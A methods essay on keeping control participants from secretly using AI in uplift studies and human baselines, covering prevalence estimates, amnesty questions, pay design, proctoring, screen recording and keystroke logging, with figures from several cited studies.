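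Estimates also vary with how AI use is measured. In the first Prolific study, the researchers' own classifier put AI use at 33.3%, while a commercial detector put it at 28.5% on the same texts. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something. Some of the answers had obviously come from a chatbot, but people also copy text for innocent reasons, so the 45% is closer to an upper bound on AI use than an estimate of it. The paper also distinguishes people who get help with part of an answer from people who hand the entire study to an AI agent. A prevalence figure counts each of them as one user, although they may affect the result very differently. A team that borrows a rate should therefore check what gain (H in the earlier formula) goes with it.

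Rates of AI use among crowdworkers could overestimate the rate in a supervised study. Crowdworkers are paid by the piece, so finishing faster raises their hourly income, and many complete a lot of tasks. In the survey that Zulkey describes, 40% of respondents had completed seven or more surveys in the previous 24 hours. Uplift studies seldom recruit from crowdwork platforms. Paskov and colleagues found that they mostly recruit through partner organisations, social media or targeted outreach. Someone who has agreed to spend eight weeks in a supervised laboratory has less to gain from using AI to save time, and fewer chances to do so. In the laboratory virus trial, about 5% of the control arm admitted any AI use.

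The same rates could be too low for experts who work unsupervised. In the second Prolific study, people who often used ChatGPT in daily life were about 19 percentage points more likely than others to use it for the task. Software engineers, a common choice for human baselines, now use AI in much of their daily work. Their baseline tasks also take hours, while a crowdworker's take minutes, so they have far more opportunities to use AI. The summarising studies also date from mid-2023, when a chatbot could save a crowdworker some typing but could not do several hours of an engineer's work. Current systems can do that much.

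None of these studies measured hidden AI use among experts working at home on long tasks, which is the case that matters most for many human baselines. Until one does, planning with a range seems sensible. For a supervised study that blocks AI tools, 5% to 15% would be reasonable. For unsupervised work with a clear rule, 15% to 35% is closer to the evidence, and a team whose participants use AI every day should also check whether its conclusion holds at 50%. The exact rate hardly matters if the conclusion holds at the top of the range. If it fails near the bottom, the team needs closer supervision or a different design, because a better estimate of prevalence won't help.

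### The amnesty question

Once a study is under way, the cheapest way to estimate AI use is to ask the participants. With an amnesty question, researchers ask participants after they finish whether they used AI, and promise not to penalize them for saying yes. In the second Prolific study, Veselovsky and colleagues told participants that they would be paid even if they had used AI, and that their answers would not harm their Prolific accounts. They gave the same assurances to participants whose instructions had said that the researchers would be monitoring AI use.

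Participants have reasons to doubt such a promise. Of the 44 researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues who had noticed AI-written answers, about 39% rejected the submissions, the same share blocked the workers, seven withheld payment, and seven flagged or reported workers on the platform. Participants are more likely to believe the promise if they have already been paid. It should also cover anything else they might worry about, such as future invitations, their rating on the platform or, for professionals, what their employer will be told. The team has to keep the promise even when someone admits to using AI for everything.

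The wording should ask about actions and leave judgements out of it. Nguyen and Goto's direct question was whether students had "cheated" with ChatGPT, and a student who had asked for a hint and didn't consider that cheating could honestly say no. Veselovsky and colleagues asked whether people had used AI tools "to accomplish the previous task", which someone who used a chatbot for one paragraph might also deny. A better version for an uplift study or a baseline would be something like this:

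> We have sent your payment, and your answer will not affect it or future invitations. During the task, did you use a chatbot, an AI coding assistant or AI answers in a search engine, even briefly or by accident?

Anyone who says yes should then see short questions about which tool they used, for which part of the task, and for roughly how long. These answers help the team estimate how much AI use distorted the result, as well as how many people were involved.

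Researchers have to compromise on when to offer the amnesty. If participants hear about it before they start, they learn that they won't be punished for breaking the rule. In a study with many sessions, they learn the same thing by the second week if researchers ask after every session, but if researchers ask only at the end, participants have to remember what they did two months earlier. One way around this is to have participants list every resource they used, from textbooks to websites, on a short form after each session, and to hold back the amnesty question until the last day.

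Even a well-worded question will miss many users. In the second Prolific study, 31 people left unmistakable traces of AI use, such as finishing faster than anyone could read and type, or pasting text with formatting peculiar to ChatGPT's website. Only 11 of them admitted using AI. But the question also found another 31 users who had left no such traces and whom the classifier had missed.

The confession rate of 11 out of 31 gives only a rough correction factor. If the control participants in the laboratory virus trial admitted AI use at the same rate, the four who did so would represent about eleven users. Because 31 is a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 53%, which gives between eight and nineteen users. People who paste in a chatbot's answer unread may also be more or less candid than people who ask it for occasional help. Laboratory volunteers who have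 known the staff for two months might be more honest than crowdworkers, or more embarrassed to admit it.

Zero admissions do not show that a study is free of AI use either. Suppose a team wants to be 95% sure that AI use is below its tolerance of 11%. If everyone who used AI admitted it, a pilot of 26 participants with no admissions would be enough. If only about a third of users admit it, the team needs about 75 participants with no admissions, which is more people than many studies have in their control arm.

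## Choosing the setting, the pay and the access rules

Researchers can prevent some hidden AI use by carefully choosing where participants work, how to pay them and what to forbid. Universities have similarly tried to prevent contract cheating by setting assignments that students have less reason or opportunity to outsource. No type of assignment has proved immune, but the research suggests which conditions make cheating more tempting.

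### Which assignments students outsource

In their survey of Australian universities, Bretag, Harper and colleagues also asked students how likely contract cheating was for each of 13 types of assessment. About a third thought it likely for assignments that count heavily towards the final mark or have a short deadline, according to *Educators need more resources to tackle contract cheating in universities*, a summary from the journal's publisher. The share was 19% for tasks that require research, analysis and thinking, and 10% for tasks that develop professional skills.

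Harper notes in *Academic Integrity in Higher Education* that cheating websites can deliver an assignment within an hour, and short answers almost instantly, so short deadlines may not prevent cheating, although some educators had believed they would. Breaking a course into a series of small graded tasks doesn't seem to help much either. The Conversation's *Doing away with essays won't necessarily stop students cheating* reports that students ranked such tasks as the third most likely type to be outsourced.

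Students thought contract cheating was least likely in work done in class, vivas, personalised tasks and reflections on a practical placement, but their behaviour matches these opinions only loosely. Study International reports that students ordered every type of assessment from cheating websites, including reflections and placement work, and that no type was immune among the cases detected at two universities. Supervised work isn't reliably safe either, since cheating in exams was by far the most common kind that students admitted in Harper's figures.

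Students who saw lots of opportunities to cheat, or who were dissatisfied with the teaching, were more likely to expect contract cheating. *Academic integrity in Australian higher education* (Bretag, Curtis and colleagues, 2022) lists both as reasons why students cheat, but a survey can't establish that. Students who had cheated thought cheating was more likely on every type of task, and people who cheat may notice more opportunities.

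### Applying the findings to a study

Short deadlines are at least as risky in a research study. They give participants a reason to use a chatbot, and they don't make cheating harder, because a chatbot answers in seconds. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 13 hours for their longest task, and participants could stop early if they had made no real progress since the last half-hourly checkpoint. This gives people who are stuck an alternative to cheating. Researchers who measure completion times can do the same, for example by letting participants stop after six hours and recording the attempt as unfinished. They then know the task would have taken that person more than six hours, which is more useful than a false completion time of three hours.

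A large reward that depends on one result, such as a prize for the best solution, is the equivalent of a heavily weighted assignment. Dividing the study into many small tasks, each with its own score or payment, isn't obviously safer, because a chatbot can most easily do short, self-contained tasks from start to finish.

*International Predictors of Contract Cheating in Higher Education* lists lack of time, misunderstanding the topic and fear of failure among the reasons students outsource work. Researchers can reduce misunderstandings by testing the instructions on a few people first and having someone available to explain what a task requires. If most participants are likely to fail, as in the laboratory virus trial, telling them so at the start may make honest failure less embarrassing.

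Reused tasks are another weakness. Students told Harper's team that recycled assignments made cheating easy and tempting. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found questions from two public tests, Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench, posted online in full. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. They kept LAB-Bench, where participants could find very few of the questions, and asked people not to look at the answers. New, unpublished tasks avoid this problem and also stop a chatbot with web access from finding the answers.

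Personalised tasks are less useful in a study than at a university. They stop students from handing in a friend's essay, but a chatbot can write a new answer to any question. A human baseline also usually needs several people to attempt the same task. Physical work offers more protection, because a chatbot can explain how to keep cells alive but can't do the lab work.

### Defining "without AI"

Participants may disagree about what "without AI" means. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before GitHub's AI assistant Copilot, and that some technology "used to be called AI but now it's no longer AI". People also tend to judge a rule by its apparent purpose. The students in Harper's research overwhelmingly thought that sharing work wasn't cheating if they did it to help somebody, to learn or to clarify a task. A participant who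 asks a chatbot to explain an error message might reason the same way.

A list of banned products would quickly go out of date, so the rule should describe what a tool does. One possible wording is:

> Until the study ends, do not use any tool that generates answers, explanations, text or code with a language model for anything related to the study tasks. This includes AI features inside search engines, code editors and other software. If you see or use one by accident, tell us.

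Researchers then need to settle several awkward cases.

**Search engines.** To avoid AI summaries, control participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues had to remember to use Google's "Web" tab for every search. Hong and colleagues blocked the summaries, which is more reliable. Neither measure removes AI-written text from ordinary websites, but people who work without a chatbot in real life see that text too.

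**Code completion.** Ordinary code editors complete the names of variables and functions, while AI assistants can write the whole function. If the study measures what an AI assistant adds to a programmer's normal tools, the control arm should keep ordinary completion. Removing it would make the control arm unrealistically slow and exaggerate the uplift. Giving all participants a preconfigured editor is safer than asking them to find and switch off every AI feature themselves.

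**Other people.** A friend can pass on a chatbot's answer, so a ban on AI is incomplete if participants can freely ask for help. Hong and colleagues let the control arm read forums and social media but not post, comment or vote.

**Work outside study hours.** Hong and colleagues banned participants from studying the task topics between sessions. But their exit survey asked whether people had "ever" used an AI tool "during the study", which could mean during sessions or at any time over the full eight weeks. A rule that covers only the study tasks is clearer and lets students and professionals keep using AI for unrelated work. Banning all AI use for two months would probably put many people off joining.

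Even with a clear rule, two groups working without AI may not be comparable. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the novices had up to 90 minutes on most of the multiple-choice tests, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and might have scored higher with more time. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues wanted researchers to state which existing tools or ways of working the AI is meant to replace, and to agree on standard control conditions for common settings. Some current studies allow control participants only basic internet search, while others let them consult human experts.

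### Two studies with different controls

Hong and colleagues relied mainly on technical barriers, while Zhang and colleagues relied more on rules and pay.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory | Digital tasks of up to 13 hours |
| Separation | Arms worked in separate spaces | Ten people alternated between conditions; 47 others worked in only one |
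| Access to AI | Blocked on study devices and the network | Forbidden, with a log of AI calls on the study platform |
| Pay | Hourly, plus a bonus for completing the protocol | $28 or $50 an hour; no performance bonus for most people on written tasks |
| Known AI use in the control condition | 4 of 76 people | None reported, but not ruled out |

The technical barriers in the laboratory trial covered the laptops and smartphones that the researchers provided, but not participants' own computers at home. Of the 76 people in the control arm, 65 said they had never used AI, two said they had used it once and two said occasionally. The other seven didn't answer. If all seven had used AI and everybody else told the truth, 14% of the control arm would have used it.

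Excluding the four people who admitted AI use changed none of the trial's conclusions, but it could hardly have changed the one about the main outcome. Only five people in the control arm completed the core tasks. Even if all four AI users had been among them, excluding them would have left one of 72 in the control arm against four of 77 in the treatment arm, which is not a statistically significant difference. The check was more informative for growing cells, where 42 people in the control arm and 53 in the treatment arm succeeded. That difference just missed statistical significance, and excluding the four AI users would have made it significant if they had all been among the 42.

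The temptation to use AI may also have grown during the trial. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned them to an arm. Between the second and eighth weeks, the control arm became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the treatment arm became less convinced that it had. A long study should therefore continue its checks and reminders until the end. It could also offer the control arm access to the AI tools afterwards, to give them a reason to wait.

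The log in the other study could not detect the use of private accounts. It was still worth keeping, because ten participants used the study's AI tool legitimately on every other task and could easily have opened it on a task where it was not allowed. The researchers' argument that people had little incentive to cheat did not extend to the 47 people who did the coding tasks.

The results limit how much hidden AI use was possible. Accuracy was about 5% in the control arm and 17% in the AI arm. If hidden users did as well as the AI arm, at most about 30% of the control work could have involved AI, and the share could be that high only if unaided participants got nothing right. Hidden use would also have shrunk the measured uplift, so it can't explain why the uplift was large.

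The laboratory trial needed stricter controls because it found little or no uplift, which heavy contamination can also produce. Researchers don't know the result in advance, but they often know which result would matter most. If they might use a finding of "no uplift" to justify weaker safeguards, they should choose the stricter setting.

### Paying people without rewarding AI use

A flat fee makes secret AI use profitable. Suppose a task takes six hours unaided and two with AI, and the fee is $300. An honest participant earns $50 an hour, while one who secretly uses AI earns $150. If the study pays $50 an hour instead, using AI reduces the participant's earnings from $300 to $100.

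Hourly pay has this effect only if the researchers know how long people worked. Someone at home could finish in two hours and report six, so hourly pay suits a laboratory or office better than unsupervised work. It also gives participants no reason to hurry, so a baseline that measures time may come out too slow.

Performance bonuses can encourage cheating as well as effort. One compromise is to pay an hourly wage plus a bonus for following the procedure, for example by attending every session and handing in complete notes, whatever the result. The completion bonus in the laboratory trial may have worked somewhat like this, if it mainly rewarded people for staying to the end. A study that needs to represent determined attackers may still have to reward success, in which case it should control access to AI more tightly.

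### What practitioners propose

One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected cheating to be a bigger problem in AI studies than in drug trials, because patients who don't receive an experimental drug usually can't get it elsewhere. Another risk is spillover, in which AI help reaches the control arm indirectly, for instance when someone in the treatment arm shares a useful method over lunch.

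The practitioners suggested several ways to reduce these risks:

- scheduling the two arms at different times, or recruiting people from different places so that they are unlikely to meet
- providing restricted laptops or blocking AI websites on the network
- monitoring the control arm's AI use and removing people who break the rule
- offering an amnesty after the study
- designing pay so that people have a reason to comply

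Separate schedules reduce spillover but do not stop a participant from using a private chatbot account. Researchers can remove only the rule-breakers they catch, and removing them can bias the result.

The proposals come from experience, and the interviews did not test how well they work. The closest experimental evidence comes from the second Prolific study, in which asking participants directly not to use AI and adding a small obstacle together reduced estimated AI use by a little under half. Stronger barriers in a laboratory might reduce it further, but nobody seems to have randomly assigned participants to different levels of control in a long study.

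One practitioner also suggested using AI agents as stand-in participants in pilot studies to find flaws in the tasks. Researchers could use the same pilot to estimate how much a participant might gain by secretly using AI. If an agent completes the task in ten minutes, the study needs strong barriers to AI use or a different task. If it makes little progress, the researchers can probably be less strict, although a skilled person with the same AI might still get further.

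Strict control also makes a study less realistic. Paskov and colleagues explain that longer studies in natural settings are closer to real use than short, tightly controlled ones, but more open to contamination and spillover.

### When people refuse to work without AI

Strict rules can bias a study before anyone has a chance to cheat. METR (2026) reports that this happened in a follow-up to its 2025 trial of experienced open-source programmers. The follow-up began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

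More developers than before declined to take part in METR's study because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks assigned to the AI-free condition, and one finished none of them.

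Developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% faster, but both estimates were compatible with AI slowing people down. METR thinks the real benefit was probably larger, because the missing people and tasks were likely to be the ones AI helps most. The ban on AI may not be the only reason they were missing, since METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

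Holding back tasks can distort a result as much as cheating does. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would take equally long without AI. AI would save 10% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30, so the average saving is 25%. If the developer withholds 20 of the 30 tasks where AI helps most, the average saving on the remaining tasks is about 16%. By the dilution formula, contamination would have to reach 35% to lower the estimate that much.

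Tighter supervision can reduce contamination, but it may worsen selection bias. The people who refuse to join may be those who would have secretly used AI, so a strict study could find little cheating and still underestimate the uplift. In a human baseline, the effect of losing them is harder to predict. The developers who are still willing to work without AI might be unusually good at it, or they might need the money.

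When people leave also matters. If they decline before randomisation, the two arms remain comparable, but the result applies to a narrower group. If they leave after learning that they are in the control arm, the arms may no longer be comparable. The ban on AI doesn't appear to have driven people out of the laboratory trial, since 12 people in the control arm and 13 in the treatment arm left early or missed too many sessions. The trial's participants were mostly undergraduates learning laboratory skills, though, while METR's developers had to give up tools they used in their normal jobs.

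METR is considering several changes. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more developers to accept the rule. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would prevent them from choosing which ones to submit, but the tasks would no longer come from their own work. Assigning each developer to use AI on every task or on none would make them less selective about which tasks they submit, but it would also make them even more likely to decline to take part and give the study less statistical power.

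Researchers can gauge how serious the problem is by recording how many people decline, at what stage and why, and by asking those who join whether they held anything back. If many heavy AI users refuse, it may be more practical to compare two AI models, as in METR's experiment with Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. That design doesn't require anyone to give up AI entirely, but it measures only what the newer model adds to the older one.

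## Supervising participants by proctoring and screen recording

Clear rules and sensible pay reduce the temptation to use AI, but researchers still need to know whether participants complied. The most direct way to find out is to watch them work. Universities have long done this in exam halls, and during the pandemic many began doing it by webcam. In a Dutch experiment, webcam proctoring caught almost nobody who set out to cheat. The evidence that it deters cheating is somewhat better, though indirect.

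### Kinds of proctoring

| Kind | What it shows | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| In the room | The person, the desk and, from behind, the screen | Brief AI use while the supervisor is looking elsewhere |
| Live by camera | The person's face, part of the room and sometimes the screen | Anything outside the camera's view |
| Recorded and reviewed later | The same, with the option to replay it | Everything in recordings that nobody watches |
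| Automated flagging | Unusual movement, sound, typing or switching between windows | AI use that looks like ordinary work |
| Locked browser | Nothing by itself, but it blocks other tabs and programs | Use of a second device |

Many products combine several of these. A webcam can show someone picking up a phone but not what is on their monitor, which is all a screen recording shows. The screen recording is usually more informative for detecting undisclosed AI use on a computer task.

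### How often proctoring catches people

Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, tested a widely used program that monitors video, sound and keystrokes and gives each recording a suspicion score from 0 to 100. They paid 30 computer science students at the University of Twente to take a mock exam. They told six to cheat in ways of their own choosing and five to act nervously, while the other 19 behaved as they would in a real exam.

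The software flagged none of the six cheats. Staff who reviewed the recordings without knowing the students' roles caught one, the student whom the software had locked out several times when she tried to switch screens. The software flagged none of the 24 honest students, and the reviewers flagged one.

| | Cheats caught | Honest students flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
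| Software | 0 of 6 | 0 of 24 | 0% | 100% |
| Human reviewers | 1 of 6 | 1 of 24 | 17% | 96% |

The reviewers therefore suspected two people and were right about one, a positive predictive value of 50% at a base rate of 20%.

Some universities review the fifth of recordings with the highest suspicion scores, however low those scores are. Reviewers following this rule would have seen only one of the six cheaters. Bergmans and colleagues then adjusted the software's settings, knowing who had cheated, and still found no settings that would move three of the six into the top fifth.

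The reviewers might have caught more if they had watched every recording in full. They did so only for recordings that scored above 30, and spot-checked those that scored 20 or less, which included one of the cheats. They also found whole recordings so boring that all of them ended up clicking through the flagged moments instead.

With only six cheats, these rates are very uncertain. The reviewers' true sensitivity could be from under 1% to 64%. The cheats were unusually hard to catch, because they had technical skills, could plan together and were trying to beat the system. Many participants in human baselines are software engineers with similar skills, but someone who opens a chatbot out of habit may not try to hide it. A reviewer who can see the screen should catch that more often. The software may also have improved since 2021. A team that wants to rely on such a product can ask a few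 colleagues to break the rules in a pilot and count how many of them it catches.

Supervisors in the room miss a lot of cheating too. *Detecting contract cheating* (Harper, Bretag and Rundle, 2021) uses Australian survey data to compare where students said they had cheated with where staff said they had detected it. Students admitted cheating most often in exams, particularly multiple-choice ones, but staff reported detecting it relatively rarely there. Relative to what students admitted, detection was usually highest in writing-heavy tasks, supervised or not.

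Campus Morning Mail's *Student cheating that gets missed* quotes the researchers' explanation that students can glance at the boxes a neighbour has ticked, or whisper a question number and a letter. This suggests that a supervisor will notice less when the answer is a single click, so being able to see the screen matters more for multiple-choice baselines. The parallel is limited, because a participant who works alone has no neighbour to copy from, and using a chatbot takes longer than a glance.

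### Whether supervision deters cheating

Proctoring could be useful even if it catches nobody, as long as participants believe it might. Most students in the Twente experiment thought it would prevent cheating, and Bergmans and colleagues compare it to a placebo. To test whether proctoring deters cheating, researchers usually compare the scores of supervised and unsupervised people. If the unsupervised people score higher, some of them may have cheated.

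*Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* (Scherrer, Petry and colleagues, 2025) summarises a meta-analysis by Steger and colleagues (2018) of 49 studies comparing supervised and unsupervised test-takers. Unsupervised people scored 0.20 standard deviations higher, a small gap that puts the average unsupervised person above about 58% of supervised people. The gap was larger on tasks whose answers were easy to find online. It did not differ significantly between high-stakes and low-stakes tests, so paid studies with nothing at stake aren't obviously exempt.

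The gap between unsupervised and supervised scores cannot show how many people cheated. If supervision stops all cheating and has no other effect, the gap equals the share of people who cheat multiplied by their average gain (c × H in the dilution formula). A gap of 0.20 standard deviations could mean that 20% of people cheat and gain one standard deviation each, or that 5% cheat and gain four each.

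Steger and colleagues suggest that people may score higher without supervision because they are less anxious, rather than because they cheat. Karim and colleagues randomly assigned 295 people to take tests with or without webcam recording. The people who weren't recorded scored higher on a test with searchable answers, but not on abstract pattern puzzles. Anxiety should have lowered the recorded group's scores on both, so cheating seems the better explanation in this experiment.

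Other studies found little sign of cheating. Chan and Ahn (2023) compared the scores of nearly 2,000 students in 18 courses before and after American universities moved their exams online in spring 2020. Individual students' scores in the unsupervised online exams closely resembled their earlier scores in person. *Online proctored assessment during COVID-19* found no convincing evidence that students in a Dutch economics programme cheat more when supervised by webcam than in the room. In a Chinese experiment that Scherrer and colleagues describe as surprising, students cheated more often when a supervisor was present. A reminder about academic integrity before the test reduced cheating in both groups, and a research team could easily add one.

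Scherrer and colleagues also ran an experiment under conditions close to those of a paid research study. They recruited people in Germany through Prolific for an intelligence test of about two and a half hours and paid them a flat fee of £25.84. They recorded 74 of the people who agreed to webcam recording and left 75 unrecorded. A third group of 77 had refused. Recording made no significant difference to scores overall. On a test of generating ideas, where a chatbot could have helped, the recorded group did better than the people who had refused.

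The researchers saw cheating in only 4% of the recorded group, mostly people taking notes or photographing the screen during memory tasks. This is a minimum, because they recorded faces and not screens, so a chatbot open in another window would not have appeared.

Most of this evidence predates chatbots. Steger and colleagues covered studies published up to 2017, when a question was "searchable" only if its answer was already on a website. A chatbot can now answer many questions that were not searchable then, so the gap between supervised and unsupervised scores may have widened for the kinds of tasks that human baselines use.

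Supervision can also distort a study, for example by making participants anxious and so lowering a human baseline. In an uplift study, researchers should supervise both arms the same way, so that any such effect applies equally to both.

### Screen recording in METR's 2025 trial

The best-documented use of screen recording to check for hidden AI use comes from METR's first trial of open-source programmers, which preceded the one that many developers declined to join. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 real tasks from their own projects, randomly allowing or forbidding AI for each task. Developers expected AI to reduce the time they took by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it.

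METR asked the developers to record their screens as they worked and to submit the recordings with each task. People with programming experience watched 128 of the recordings, totalling 143 hours, or 29% of all working time. They labelled what the developer was doing, to within about ten seconds, using categories such as writing code, reading documentation and waiting for an AI system to respond.

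Of the labelled recordings, 54 showed tasks on which the developer was not allowed to use AI. Developers used AI in three of them (about 6%), and at least one case seems to have been an accident. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 15%. The figure also leaves out another developer, whose work METR stopped collecting because of widespread cheating in the first set of tasks. METR excluded those tasks from all results.

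Contamination at this level would hardly have changed the result. If forbidden AI use slowed developers down as much as permitted use did, a 6% rate means the true slowdown was about 20% instead of 19%. Even a 15% rate would raise it only to about 23%. The recordings also showed the opposite problem, with developers never prompting AI in 16% of the labelled recordings where it was allowed.

The 6% may be too low for long tasks, because developers have more to gain from AI in a long task and the team, finding labelling slow, started with the shorter recordings. Many developers also didn't record small changes they made after code review. METR let developers use search engines in both conditions, so an AI answer at the top of a results page might not have counted as forbidden use.

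In studies that measure time, researchers can also use recordings to check the hours that people report. On the tasks where METR could compare the two, the slowdown was 24% based on developers' own reports and 25% based on the length of the recordings.

### Other recent studies

In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) required participants to record all their work. Participants translated mathematical proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check them, without AI tools in one week and with any tools they liked in the other. Seven people produced over 80 hours of video. The researchers excluded an eighth who did not record the videos separately, and one of the seven did not share the recording for one problem.

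The researchers had watched only some of the recordings by the time they published, and they analyzed only the week in which AI was allowed, so they hadn't yet confirmed that anyone followed the ban on AI in the other week. But the recordings did show that participants had used AI tools they later left out of a questionnaire. They were allowed to use AI and had no obvious reason to hide it, so they had probably just forgotten. Researchers who ask about forbidden use should expect some honest omissions as well as lies.

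In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) tried to stop participants from passing study material to an outside chatbot. The participants, recruited on Prolific, prepared for a negotiation by reading 15 documents, either with one of three AI interfaces or with no AI. The study website blocked copying and pasting during the task and intercepted the keyboard shortcuts for taking a screenshot. It ended the session after three screenshot attempts, and the researchers excluded the data.

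Of the 1,712 people who entered the study, 800 completed it and met the inclusion criteria. People drop out of online studies for many reasons, so this loss is weak evidence about the screenshot rule. The rule also detects only one way of using a chatbot, and it would have missed the people in the German experiment who photographed their screens.

### What a recording leaves out

The most obvious way to evade this supervision is to use a second device. A screen recording doesn't show a phone, and a laptop camera shows little below a person's chest. Reviewers in the Twente experiment found that asking students to scan the room with their cameras didn't help much, because the videos were blurred or left out the desk. An in-person supervisor can collect phones at the door. For participants at home, a second camera that shows the desk and hands would help, but they may find it intrusive.

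AI features in ordinary software cause a different problem, because the AI use is visible but easy to overlook. A reviewer may not be able to tell whether a line of code came from ordinary completion or from a language model, and an AI summary may be on screen for only a few seconds as the participant scrolls past. A preconfigured editor makes reviewing much easier. Reviewers can also use a log of typing and pasting to find the moments worth watching.

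People also do some of their work off camera. A participant could stop recording, ask a chatbot for a plan during lunch and come back with it in mind. Reviewers might notice that someone who was stuck before the break now knows exactly what to do. That is a reason to ask the participant about it, but not proof of AI use, since people also solve problems on their own during breaks.

### Privacy and dropout

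Supervision software often collects far more than a study needs. Ad Valvas, the newspaper of a university in Amsterdam, reported that Proctorio has full access to the websites students visit during an exam and checks which files they download. A security flaw, since fixed, would have let criminals record students through their webcams and get into their email and payment accounts. A Dutch appeal court let the University of Amsterdam use the software in 2021 because large numbers of students couldn't enter its buildings for exams, but the newspaper notes that the verdict might differ after the pandemic.

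Professionals who record their own computers may also expose passwords, private messages or an employer's code. METR promised its developers that nobody outside the organisation would see their videos, but warned that it might analyse the videos with private language models. Lending people a laptop for the study, or having them create a separate user account, would keep most private material out of the recordings. A fixed date for deleting the videos would also help.

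Some participants withdraw rather than be supervised. In the experiment by Karim and colleagues, 30% of participants withdrew when the test was supervised and 19% when it was not, according to Bergmans and colleagues. At those rates, a supervised study has to recruit 16% more people than an unsupervised one to end up with the same number of participants. Scherrer and colleagues lost 15% of those assigned to recording and 11% of those assigned to no recording, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In both experiments, the groups differed only in supervision. In an uplift study that supervises both arms, a similar loss would mostly narrow the range of people to whom the result applies.

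### How much footage to review

Reviewing every recording in full takes a lot of time. The developers in METR's study worked for roughly 490 hours, and a reviewer would need about three months of full-time work to watch all of it at normal speed. Scherrer and colleagues played most of their webcam footage at eight times normal speed, which cuts about 190 hours of testing to 24 hours of viewing. A reviewer can still spot someone reaching for a phone at that speed. On a screen recording, however, a chatbot window that was open for 30 seconds would appear for less than four, and an accepted code suggestion would be easy to miss.

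The alternative is to review a random sample. If a share p of sessions contains AI use, and reviewers watch n sessions chosen at random and miss nothing, the chance that they see at least one case is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If participants use AI in 5% of sessions and a team reviews 30 sessions at random, the chance that at least one of the reviewed sessions includes AI use is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The team would need to review 59 sessions to raise the chance to 95%.

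But reviewers miss some AI use. If they notice only a share s of the sessions that contain it, p × s replaces p in the formula. The table shows the effect of these misses, using the Twente reviewers' detection rate of one in six as a pessimistic case. The last column gives the highest rate of AI use that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, if a team reviews 30 sessions and finds nothing.

| Share of AI use that reviewers notice | Chance of seeing a case in 30 sessions (5% contain AI use) | Sessions needed for a 95% chance | Highest plausible rate after 30 clean sessions |
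|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79% | 59 | 10% |
| Half | 53% | 119 | 19% |
| One in six | 22% | 358 | 57% |

For a team with a tolerance of 11%, 30 clean sessions are therefore just enough if reviewers notice every case of AI use, but far too few if they notice half. The team can estimate s by planting a few test cases in the reviewers' queue, such as recordings in which a colleague uses AI briefly during a long task.

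If sessions are long, reviewers may want to watch only part of each. They are more likely to see brief AI use if they watch short segments spread across the session rather than one continuous block. Suppose someone uses AI for 20 minutes in the middle of an eight-hour session. A reviewer who watches one random hour has about a one in five chance of seeing any of it. Watching five minutes out of every 40, which also adds up to an hour, raises the chance to about 63%.

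The sample should also cover every participant. Suppose 20 people complete ten sessions each, and one of them uses AI in all ten. Reviewers who pick 30 of the 200 sessions at random have a 19% chance of missing that person. If they instead pick one session from each participant, they watch only 20 sessions and are certain to include one in which that person used AI. METR's experience with the developer who cheated throughout the first set of tasks suggests doing this early, while there is still time to recruit a replacement.

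## Recording typing, pasting and drafts

Software can search a log of typing and pasting in seconds, whereas a person has to watch a screen recording. The log can show whether a long answer was written sentence by sentence or appeared all at once, which is impossible to tell from the finished text. Logging works best against people who paste or retype a chatbot's answer, and poorly against people who only take ideas from one.

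### What a typing log contains

In *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*, Crossley, Holmes and colleagues (2024) used a script built into a web page to record activity only in the study's own text boxes. For every key press and mouse click, it stored the start and end time, the cursor position, the change to the text, and whether that change was typing, a deletion or a paste. Thibault and Sorokin (2024) point out in *Biometric Key Logging in Authentic Learning Environments* that nobody can extract this information from a finished document, so researchers have to collect it while the person is writing.

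People composing a text pause to think and revise, while people copying one mostly type straight through. Crossley and colleagues compared 500 essays that online workers had composed with the same 500 essays retyped by other workers.

| Average per essay | Composing | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a pause | 1.6 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| Pause before a sentence | 12.7 seconds | 3.9 seconds |
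| Insertions into earlier text | 33 | 4 |
| Words deleted | 115 | 17 |
| Final text as a share of all text typed | 82% | 95% |
| Pauses inside words | 409 | 765 |

The copyists paused more often in the middle of words, perhaps because they had to keep looking back at the original.

### Telling composing from copying

Education researchers tested this idea on contract cheating before chatbots were common. In *Detecting Academic Misconduct Using Learning Analytics*, Trezise, Ryan and colleagues (2019) had 62 university students compose a text, retype their own work and retype somebody else's. Statistical clustering separated composing from both kinds of retyping. That is encouraging, but it also means an honest participant who drafts on paper and then types up the result may look like a copyist.

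Crossley and colleagues trained a classifier that misclassified only three of 300 essays not used in training. This probably overstates how well it would do in practice, because the essays were composed by one group of people and copied by another, at different times, and the classifier may partly have learned to tell the groups apart. At least one of the misclassified essays came from a supposedly genuine writer who had inserted almost nothing. The researchers couldn't tell whether this writer had planned carefully or used text from an early language model.

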